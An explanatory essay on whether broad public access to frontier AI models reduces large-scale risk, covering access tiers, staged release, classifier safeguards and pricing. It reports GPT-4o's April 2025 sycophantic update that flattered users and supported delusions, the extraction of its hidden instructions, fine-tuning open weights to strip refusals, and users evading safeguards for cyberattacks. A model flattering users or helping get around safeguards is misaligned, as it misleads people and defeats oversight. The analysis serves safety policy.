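# Broad public access to frontier AI as a safety consideration

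## Who can use a frontier model, and when

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models. For each new model, they decide who may use it, in what form and from what date, and in 2026 the US government began to take part in those decisions. Broad access matters for safety because it could make each of several large-scale harms more or less likely: a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or power grids, an engineered pathogen, an AI system that escapes human control, or a small group using AI to seize power. People who worry about all of these harms disagree about whether broad access makes them more or less likely.

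Saying that a company has "released" a model means little without saying who can use it and how. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) call each way of using a model an "access style". Chatting with a model is one style, and fine-tuning it (training it further on one's own data) is another. They call the full set of styles that a company grants across all its users an "access regime". In their example, a company gives the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a government safety institute, fine-tuning access to trusted researchers, and a chat window to the public.

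### The levels of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged release options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The seven levels below adapt this scale to how companies release frontier models in 2026.

| Level | Who gets in | What the provider can see, filter or withdraw | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's staff and the AI agents that work for them | Everything, provided that the company monitors itself | Research progress made with the model, including successor models |
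| Government testing | Public agencies and institutes that assess risks | The provider can end the test, but may see little of classified work | What the testers have learned |
| Trusted access | Vetted people and organisations | Identity and use; the provider can drop any one user, and often filters less | Software flaws already found, designs already made |
| Paid API (a connection for developers' software) | Developers and firms with an account | Traffic, filters, rate limits, bans; less knowledge of the people behind a developer's product | Outputs already delivered |
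| Paid app | Subscribers | The same, plus control of the interface | Outputs already delivered |
| Free tier | Nearly anyone | The same, with usage caps and the weakest knowledge of who the user is | Outputs already delivered |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing after the download | The release itself |

A frontier model's developer can use it before anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will first run inside the companies that develop them. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, is a well-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour internal review for the first time. Anthropic designed and carried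 out the review, and judged the result itself, to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure.

Outside testers get access next. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, which evaluated it for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. These testers cannot necessarily stop a model's release. Some testing work is also secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a US executive order under which national security agencies build a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The order also provides for "trusted partners" who may receive frontier models early. Agencies choose these partners through internal processes, so outsiders cannot easily check the threshold or the list.

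Under trusted access, a provider admits selected users and often gives them more access than the public gets. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetting can also extend to less capable models. Security teams can apply through Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which rank below the Mythos class.

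Solaiman points out that a provider cannot fully monitor whether an approved user shares a screen or password with somebody else, though she still considers gating a real barrier. Kembery and Reed found in 2024 that OpenAI's safety framework referred to restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counts as trusted.

With the API, the paid app and the free tier, the model stays on the provider's computers, an arrangement called hosted access. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it placed classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse, between the user and the model. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or was suspected of being distillation (collecting a model's outputs to train a competing model), an older and weaker model answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this affected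 fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that it would catch some harmless requests. It also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from other companies' platforms, because some attacks only become visible across many requests.

Access to Fable 5 depended on price and computing capacity as well as safety. API customers had full access from the first day, at $10 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) and $50 per million output tokens. App subscribers could use it at no extra cost for two weeks. After that, they were to buy credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to restore it to their plans.

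Hosted access is reversible, at least in part. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export control directive. No provider can do this with open weights, because people can copy and share them without limit. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model at little cost until it stops refusing requests. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

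A hosted model can become open if its weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for a time before publishing the weights, but Solaiman recounts that somebody leaked them after 12 days. A restriction on access therefore works only while the weights stay secure, whether the model is deployed internally or through a public app.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

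The idea of holding back a language model for safety dates from February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026. It announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release, and meant it to give people time to assess each version and discuss its implications before the next.

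OpenAI conceded from the start that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the model, which would give people another route to the same capability. By May, it was citing this as one reason to release the next larger version, since many actors could already train something comparable.

When OpenAI finished the staged release of GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, so the last step looked small. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. It is unclear whether staging worked. The nine-month delay may have helped people prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough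 for the delay to matter, and there was no all-at-once release of GPT-2 to compare it with. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, credits partnerships with other institutions for the company's growing confidence in publishing.

Two later proposals tried to improve on this. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. Auditors who get their access from the developer may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. A board would remove that pressure and could also admit a wider range of users. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) focused on control rather than timing. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the system without handing it over. For this to work, the developer must restrict what users can do and prevent them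 from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. GPT-2's release did not meet that definition, because every stage ended with files that anyone could download.

Most large companies came to work in something like Shevlane's way, but gave access to nearly everyone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached a million users in five days, according to United Nations University's *The Great AI Release*. Over the next few years, developers defended quick public releases as "iterative deployment", which meant releasing successive models in small steps so that they and society could learn from each. Early experience lent this some support. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing beforehand. This also counts against hasty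 release, and the Centre uses it to argue for regulation before deployment.

Restricted release returned on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview but offered the model only to partners who maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It was the first system card Anthropic had written for a model it was not making generally available. OpenAI had feared what people might do with GPT-2's fluent text, but Anthropic had already watched its model find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic stated that its own safety policy did not require the restriction.

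This level of capability was restricted for nine weeks, until Fable 5 was released. The arrangement that followed is still in place at the end of the year. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users can use Fable, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### The dispute

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers divided people who agreed about the danger. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the company's reasoning that the industry needed time to prepare. In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Nolan (2026) reported that some security experts and open-source developers disagreed, arguing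 that the world would be safer if every defender, not only those Anthropic had picked, could use the model to find and patch flaws.

The first position rests on the principle that dangerous capability should reach a few users first, and perhaps only ever a few. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a strict version. Its highest tier, for the most capable systems, gives users hosted or similarly controlled access based on legitimate need and organisational responsibility. Identity checks and logs make every use traceable to an accountable party, and the provider can revoke access. The paper also sets a boundary above that tier, beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system.

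People who regard wide access as a protection argue that many users find faults that testers miss, that many defenders can fix more than a few can, and that no small group gains a decisive advantage if everyone has roughly the same tools.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, replies to the principle of few hands first while granting much of the danger. It observes that delaying only public release holds back the public but not the most powerful actors, since the company can keep using the model, including to build the next one. The post recommends against delaying public deployment unless development and internal use slow down as well. The recommendation is tentative, and the post concedes that public release lets competitors speed up their own AI research, which it considers plausibly the biggest drawback.

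### Access as a safety good

To say that public access is a safety good is to make a comparison. It means that the expected amount of large-scale harm is lower when the public has a given capability than when fewer people hold the same capability. "Expected" has its usual sense: each possible harm counts in proportion to its size and its probability. The difference can be written as

Δ = A − D − P

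Here A is the expected harm that wide access adds by equipping attackers and speeding up AI development among rivals. D is the expected harm it prevents through earlier discovery of faults, better preparation and broader defence. P is the expected harm it prevents because no small group has the capability to itself. Wide access improves safety when Δ is negative.

Two people could agree on every fact about hacking and still recommend opposite policies, because they differ in how much they trust the few who would otherwise hold the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person sets A at 2, D at 1 and P at 1.5. Wide access then lowers expected harm by half a unit. If the other person accepts the same figures for attack and defence but trusts those few and sets P at zero, wide access raises expected harm by one unit.

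The alternative to broad access is a world in which the model exists but fewer people have it. Whether a company should train the model at all is a separate question. Who has access also matters, because a company's own staff, fifty vetted firms and a security agency pose different dangers. If an equivalent model is freely available elsewhere, A, D and P all shrink, and the decision matters less either way. The time frame matters too. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delay is good for preventing misuse in the near term, unclear in the medium term, and probably bad in the long term.

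Many of the usual arguments for access fall outside this test. Kembery and Reed list three harms of too much restriction: slower safety research, the loss of valuable applications, and a more unequal distribution of decision-making power over AI. Slower safety research belongs in the comparison because it increases later risk. The loss of applications is a matter of innovation and consumer benefit. Unequal power is mainly a question of fairness when it means that people from some backgrounds have less say than others, but it becomes a question of safety when the inequality is large enough for someone to abuse it on a large scale. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* mentions that published language models may help people adapt the technology to languages with very few written texts, which is a good reason to publish such models but does not make a catastrophe less likely.

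## What free tiers, APIs and developer products give their users

Anyone in a supported location can use Claude for free with an email address, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. As of November 2026, Anthropic gives free users its smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, rather than a frontier model, and reserves Opus and Fable for paying customers. OpenAI similarly limited its free accounts in August 2026 to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, as Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports. When OpenAI later released the stronger GPT-6 Astra, it excluded the free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to Renascence.

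In late 2026, members of the public therefore have to pay to use frontier models, and those who pay more can do more with them. This weakens any argument for public access that counts every AI user as a potential defender or fault-finder, because most of what free users can contribute comes from work with weaker models.

### What each price buys

The table compares the plans for individuals. Its ChatGPT prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, except for Plus, which costs about $20. The message estimate for Plus dates from the rollout of GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

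| Price per month | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Sonnet and Haiku; no coding agent | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026); unlimited text chat, with caps on uploads and images |
| About $20 | Pro: adds Opus and the coding agent Claude Code; Fable only at extra cost | Plus: GPT-6 Astra, an estimated 5 to 45 messages per five hours; the coding agent Codex |
| $100 | Max: five times Pro's usage; Fable for up to half of the weekly limit | Pro 100: adds the slower, stronger GPT-6 Pro and more use of Codex |
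| Above $100 | Ultra: ten times Pro's weekly usage, with the same half share for Fable | Pro 200: more usage; Pro 500: the most usage and the fastest versions |

Free and paid plans differ most in the agents they include. An agent works through a task by itself, opening files, running programs, checking the results and trying again. Claude's free plan can search the web and run code to create files, but it doesn't include Claude Code, scheduled tasks or the tool that works inside a web browser. Anthropic's Pro plan, which costs $20 a month, includes all three. OpenAI's free plan was somewhat more generous in June 2026 and included limited use of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*.

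Subscribers cannot easily tell how much work their plan covers. OpenAI warns that its agent allowance does not cover a fixed number of tasks, since a hard task on a strong model uses it up faster. OpenAI says it later doubled the allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500 but left Plus unchanged. Anthropic may add further weekly or monthly caps at its discretion, and at busy times it gives priority only to Max, Ultra and business customers. A small firm on the $20 plan that needed help during a widespread cyberattack would therefore have lower priority than those customers, at a time when many others would probably need help too.

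Computing capacity and competition have shaped these limits as much as safety has. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid plans as a promotion until 19 July 2026, according to its *Claude Fable models on your plan*. From the next day, Max subscribers could use half of their weekly limit on Fable, while Pro subscribers received a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay by usage. The regular limits also fell by a third that day because a period of bonus usage ended, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Willison (2026), in *18th July 2026*, argued that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol meant Anthropic could no longer leave Fable out of subscriptions while capacity was short, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model.

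Developers pay for the API by the token, with no monthly plan. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2, and Sonnet 5.5 a quarter. The API is the cheapest way to use a frontier model occasionally, because someone with a single hard question can pay a few cents for the answer. It is also the only way a small company can build the model into its own product. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists three standard levels of rate limits, and a customer who needs more than the highest level has to negotiate with the sales team.

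Small organisations can buy business plans, but these also limit use of the strongest settings. OpenAI allows ChatGPT Business Standard users 15 messages a month to its Pro models, and Business Premium users 50 a week.

### One model, two products

Because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, the difference between them lies in the classifiers.

When a user asks Fable 5.2 for help with a piece of network software, classifiers first check whether the request, or the answer the model begins to give, falls into a guarded area of cybersecurity or biology. If no classifier fires, Fable answers with its full capabilities. If the cybersecurity classifier fires, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. For biology, the substitute is Opus 5. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but API customers must configure it themselves.

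Mythos has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and approval in one loosens the safeguards only for that field. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a drug researcher admitted to the life sciences programme can ask Mythos about molecular design, but the cybersecurity safeguards stay on.

OpenAI divides its products similarly. Its cybersecurity service, Daybreak, requires approval, and one version, Daybreak Red, requires a second approval. OpenAI also offers its GPT-5.5 Rosalind Discovery model only to selected Enterprise customers.

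How useful the public version is to a defender depends on its classifiers, which are deliberately crude. Anthropic writes rules that separate allowed from guarded content, produces training examples from them, and trains the classifier on those examples. It then adds a safety margin, so that the classifier also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. For Fable 5's launch, the company made this margin so wide that it caught almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. Launching sooner gave other users earlier access but made the model less useful to biologists.

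Dangerous and useful biology overlap, which is part of the difficulty. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that receives only the text of a request has little evidence of whether the person asking wants to develop a drug or poison someone.

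### Legitimate work that the safeguards block

Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions affected is an average over all users, and the effect can vary widely by profession. An accountant may never trigger a classifier, while at launch nearly every question from a virologist would have triggered one.

The company has since narrowed the safeguards twice. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for biology. In its own tests, this change cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Patients could now ask Fable about laboratory results and symptoms, and clinicians got more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

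In September, Anthropic began letting Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in software, which its earlier safeguards had prevented. They could not, however, have the model write exploits, the programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. The model also still handed off requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points) and the scanning of compiled programs, for which the user has no source code. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Some of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier, and some from a decision to permit work that the company had previously considered too risky.

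Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much these interventions reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, the September model scored 55.8% as Fable and 60.9% as Mythos. On a related test of scientific work, the November model scored 74.6% as Fable and 75.3% as Mythos. The public therefore gets nearly all of the model's capability for general technical work. Neither test is a good measure of performance in the guarded fields, where Fable often does not answer at all. On CVE Rediscovery, a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic measured 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, which indicates what approved users gain in one of those fields.

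All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they measure how often a classifier fires or how a score changes, not how many vaccines were delayed or flaws left unfixed because a professional received a weaker answer. Trusted access can make up for some of this loss, but it was uneven at first. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others in the US and abroad.

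### The same model with a larger budget

Two people with access to the same model can have very different power if one can afford to run many more copies for much longer. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work on a problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are further copies or smaller models that each do part of the task. A frontier lab can run its research this way. A customer would pay list prices to do the same.

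In Anthropic's example, an agent works on code for one hour, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 15,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, the reading costs $0.40 and the writing $0.60. Anthropic also charges $0.08 for each hour that a hosted agent runs, so one agent-hour costs $1.08. A research run that used 1,000 such agents for three days without a break would take 72,000 agent-hours.

| Budget | Agent-hours of Fable 5.2 at list price |
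|---|---|
| $20 | 19 |
| $100 | 93 |
| $200 | 185 |
| $77,760 | 72,000 |

A person who set aside $20 a month would need 324 years to pay for those three days. The sum is only illustrative. If the agents reread stored text, which costs far less than new text, the run would cost about $55,000. Using the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 for all the agents would bring it to about $24,000. Heavily used agents may also use far more tokens per hour than Anthropic's example assumes, raising the cost. Subscriptions are harder to compare because the companies do not state their limits in tokens, and a plan may deliver more than its price would buy through the API. But Max also includes $100 of API credit each month, which would run a thousand agents for less than six minutes at the rate above.

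Users can also pay twice the standard price for Fable 5.2 to produce text up to two and a half times as fast. They can choose how much effort a model puts into a problem before it answers, and those who can afford the higher settings get more out of the same model. At low or medium effort, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 or somewhat better, at a much lower cost.

The lab itself does not pay list prices, and it decides how to divide its computers between research and customers. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, and said this would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers. If it instead assigned 1% of the site to one research project, that project would have more than 2,200 processors day and night. Subscribers and researchers draw on the same supply, and when Anthropic kept Fable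 in its subscriptions in July, Willison wondered whether it would have to cut back on training.

How much this inequality matters depends on the task. If one agent can check a small program for flaws in an hour, a $20 subscriber can do the job as well as a lab can. Even with public access, a lab keeps most of its advantage on tasks that benefit from scale, such as searching thousands of programs for flaws or running hundreds of experiments to build a better model. So giving everyone the model does not by itself prevent a small group from having a decisive advantage.

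### What ordinary users can defend

A free chatbot can help a person decide whether an email is a fraud, explain how to secure an account, or tell them when a symptom needs a doctor. These benefits are real, but they are mostly small and individual, and only loosely connected to large-scale harm. When OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats in August 2026, its argument was about opportunity, not safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* quotes its statement that "Access shapes opportunity". Earlier that year, OpenAI had planned to carry advertisements on Free and Go to keep them affordable. Opportunity and affordability are reasons to welcome a free tier, but they don't show that it prevents a catastrophe.

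There is a stronger case that the API is protective. A small software firm can connect a model to its code and have it look for flaws before each release. A program of 100,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is about a million tokens, which Fable 5.2 can read once for $8. A thorough search would require many readings and a good deal of output, but even at a hundred times that price, or $800, it would cost less than many firms pay a programmer for a week. The firm would still need someone who can build the connection and judge the results.

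A coding agent removes much of that work because it can find a flaw, write the repair and test it. Claude Code comes with the $20 plan, so a volunteer who maintains open-source software can afford to use it. The safeguards still get in the way when a security team needs a working exploit, which is often how it proves that a flaw is serious and deserves attention before the others. Fable 5.1 passed requests for exploits to a weaker model.

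Hospitals are in a worse position than either the firm or the volunteer. To handle patient records in the United States, a hospital needs a service that complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Anthropic offers this only on its Enterprise plans, along with audit logs, which record who did what. Staff could use personal subscriptions instead, but Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* advises caution about the data people put into consumer versions. Hospitals also run much software and equipment bought from other companies, usually without the source code. To examine it themselves, they would have to scan compiled programs, a task that Fable 5.1 did not perform.

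Enterprise customers can get some of the benefit of Mythos without access to the model. Claude Security, available only on Enterprise plans, scans source code and suggests repairs for a person to review, and has run on Mythos 5.1 since September. Customers receive the repairs but cannot tell the model to attack somebody else. Such a product lets more organisations use a dangerous capability for defence without giving them the capability itself, and could reach far more of them than a programme that vets every user. But while it requires an Enterprise contract, it will mostly reach organisations that already have a security budget.

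There is little evidence that any of these products reduces harm. Two of Anthropic's customers have reported large gains, but both are companies with many engineers, and both reports concern productivity. The payments company Stripe found that Fable 5 could update a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. The investment firm Millennium used Fable 5.1 to trace a rare crash that its engineers had failed to explain for years. For Project Glasswing, the best-known defensive programme, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* gives only an adoption figure, a rise from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries by June 2026. None of these figures measures how many break-ins the tools prevented. Measuring that would require comparing similar organisations with and without a given product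 and counting the successful attacks on each.

Even with better access, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone installs the fix. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told SecurityBrief UK that individuals and organisations remain slow to update their software. A hospital that cannot take a scanner out of service to update it gains little from a list of the scanner's flaws. It may be protected most by the manufacturer's access to AI, because the manufacturer has the source code, can write the fix and can send it to every hospital at once.

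## How public use reveals faults and prepares institutions

Ordinary users can lower risk without repairing any software, because their use of a model shows its developer and everyone else what goes wrong. Developers who practise iterative deployment count on this. They release a model, and many people use it for purposes nobody at the company foresaw. When users complain about a fault or harm, or the company notices the problem in its own records, the company corrects the model. Meanwhile, schools, banks, courts and regulators change their rules and habits, so society is better prepared for the next, stronger model.

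OpenAI used an early version of this argument in June 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API. In the announcement, which LifeArchitect.ai (2026) quotes, the company reasoned that it could hardly predict what people would do with its models, so it felt "inherently safer" to use an API and "broaden access over time". This supports starting with few users and gradually adding more, with access for everyone only as the last stage.

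### Why users find faults that testers miss

Testers usually miss rare faults. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each held one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 500 times in the first week.

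Testers also miss common faults because they test under the wrong conditions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give several examples in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. A more serious case was the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could score well on patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

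### Why the steps should be small

Harm may grow faster than the gap between AI capability and institutional readiness, because a large increase in capability can defeat several existing defences at once, while a small one leaves most of them working. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Capability rises by four units over four periods, institutions start fully prepared, and the harm in each period is the square of the gap.

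| Release | How far institutions catch up after each release | Harm in periods 1 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps of one unit | One unit | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Four steps of one unit | Half a unit | 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25 | 13.5 |
| Four steps of one unit | Not at all | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 30 |
| One jump of four units in period 4 | No preparation beforehand | 0, 0, 0, 16 | 16 |

Gradual release does much less harm than the jump if institutions catch up fully, and slightly less if they catch up by half. If they don't catch up at all, gradual release is the worst option, because people live with the danger for longer. The jump would do less harm than the table shows if institutions used forecasts or test results to prepare for it.

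Institutions can catch up with a harm only if people can see it, undo or survive it, and respond before it grows out of control. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, met these conditions. Everyone could see it, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that it led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. An engineered pandemic would be just as visible, but nobody could reverse it.

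### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had even supported delusions.

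OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reward pleasant answers. In its first statement, which Willison found relatively thin, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

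Complaints spread within days. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the goals OpenAI intended. OpenAI's published model specification has a section against sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the model's hidden instructions. He compared them with the instructions in use after the rollback to find changes that might have caused the flattery.

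OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after it started the rollout. It published its first statement the next day and a much longer account on 2 May, which described how it trains and tests its updates. Willison (2025) compared the longer account to a good engineering report on a service outage. OpenAI promised to refine its training, add safeguards for honesty and let more users try models before release.

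The case supports the argument for learning from public use. Outsiders made the fault impossible to ignore, and because OpenAI hosted the model, it could restore the earlier version for everyone. But its expert testers had already warned the company, so wide release partly made up for its failure to act sooner. The flattery was also extreme. People have little reason to complain about a milder form, and users in the trial had liked the new version. OpenAI's account did not show how many people acted on bad advice before the rollback, so the case is better evidence of fast correction than of less harm overall.

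### Two cases from 2026

Misuse is harder to learn from than flattery because the people responsible hide it. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes a report Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 about people who had repeatedly got around its safeguards. They had attempted, and often carried out, harmful activities including cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and mass surveillance. Anthropic learned from real use where its safeguards were weak, but the victims may never have used the model and could not have reported a fault in it. The company had to find such cases itself, and everyone else learned of them only because it chose to publish.

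Anthropic's biology safeguards show a less harmful way to learn from public use. The company made Fable 5's first classifier too strict and loosened it later, so its early mistakes denied biologists some useful answers, a real but recoverable loss. A developer that errs toward strictness can release a model widely while initially withholding its most dangerous capabilities.

### How institutions adapt

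After each of these cases, the company changed its own product. Society also has to change, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for doing so. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or how many people have it, so safeguards and staged release don't count. The distinction comes from climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

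Bernardi and colleagues think that adaptation will matter more over time because training is getting cheaper. Rules that bind a few large developers become less effective as others become able to train similar models. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing when OpenAI trained it in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

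In the framework, harm follows five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Society can intervene before each of the last three steps by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the damage.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. To avoid the attack, governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at detecting intruders early. If the group attacks anyway, the grid is better defended if its operator has already used AI to find and patch flaws, and shares information about attacks with other operators. If the power still fails, backup generators keep hospitals running, rehearsed plans help engineers restart the grid, and compensation spreads the cost.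 No single measure has to work perfectly, because each leaves less for the next to deal with.

Choosing among such measures takes a cycle of three steps. Society first identifies, forecasts and assesses the risk. It then looks for possible responses and compares them, including their cost and their effect on useful activity. Finally, it puts the chosen responses in place and measures how well they work. In the grid example, an operator might compare the cost of more backup equipment with that of faster patching, buy the equipment, and then run a drill to time a restart.

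The cycle can begin before anyone suffers harm. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US research agencies, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Bernardi and colleagues list four sources of information for the first step. Two, records of planned training runs and tests before deployment, need no public users. Broad access improves the other two, data on how people use AI and reports of incidents.

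Public use probably also helps with one of the obstacles Bernardi and colleagues describe, a lack of shared awareness. A head teacher who has watched a free chatbot write a decent essay can see that homework has to change without reading an official report. Public use helps less with the other two obstacles, weak institutions and poor international coordination. Bernardi and colleagues take the spread of AI as given and recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt. They do not argue that wide release makes society safer.

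### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from its deployment, which is much slower than progress in the laboratory. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories had to change their layout and working methods to benefit from it. If AI spreads similarly, institutions have time to adjust, and drastic restrictions would mostly do damage.

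They also distinguish between having a product and using it well. Even if a company gives everyone a new AI product for free on the same day, people need time to change their habits and learn to avoid its risks. Some of that learning cannot start until people have the product, which is a reason to release early. It is also a reason not to expect institutions to be prepared soon after a release.

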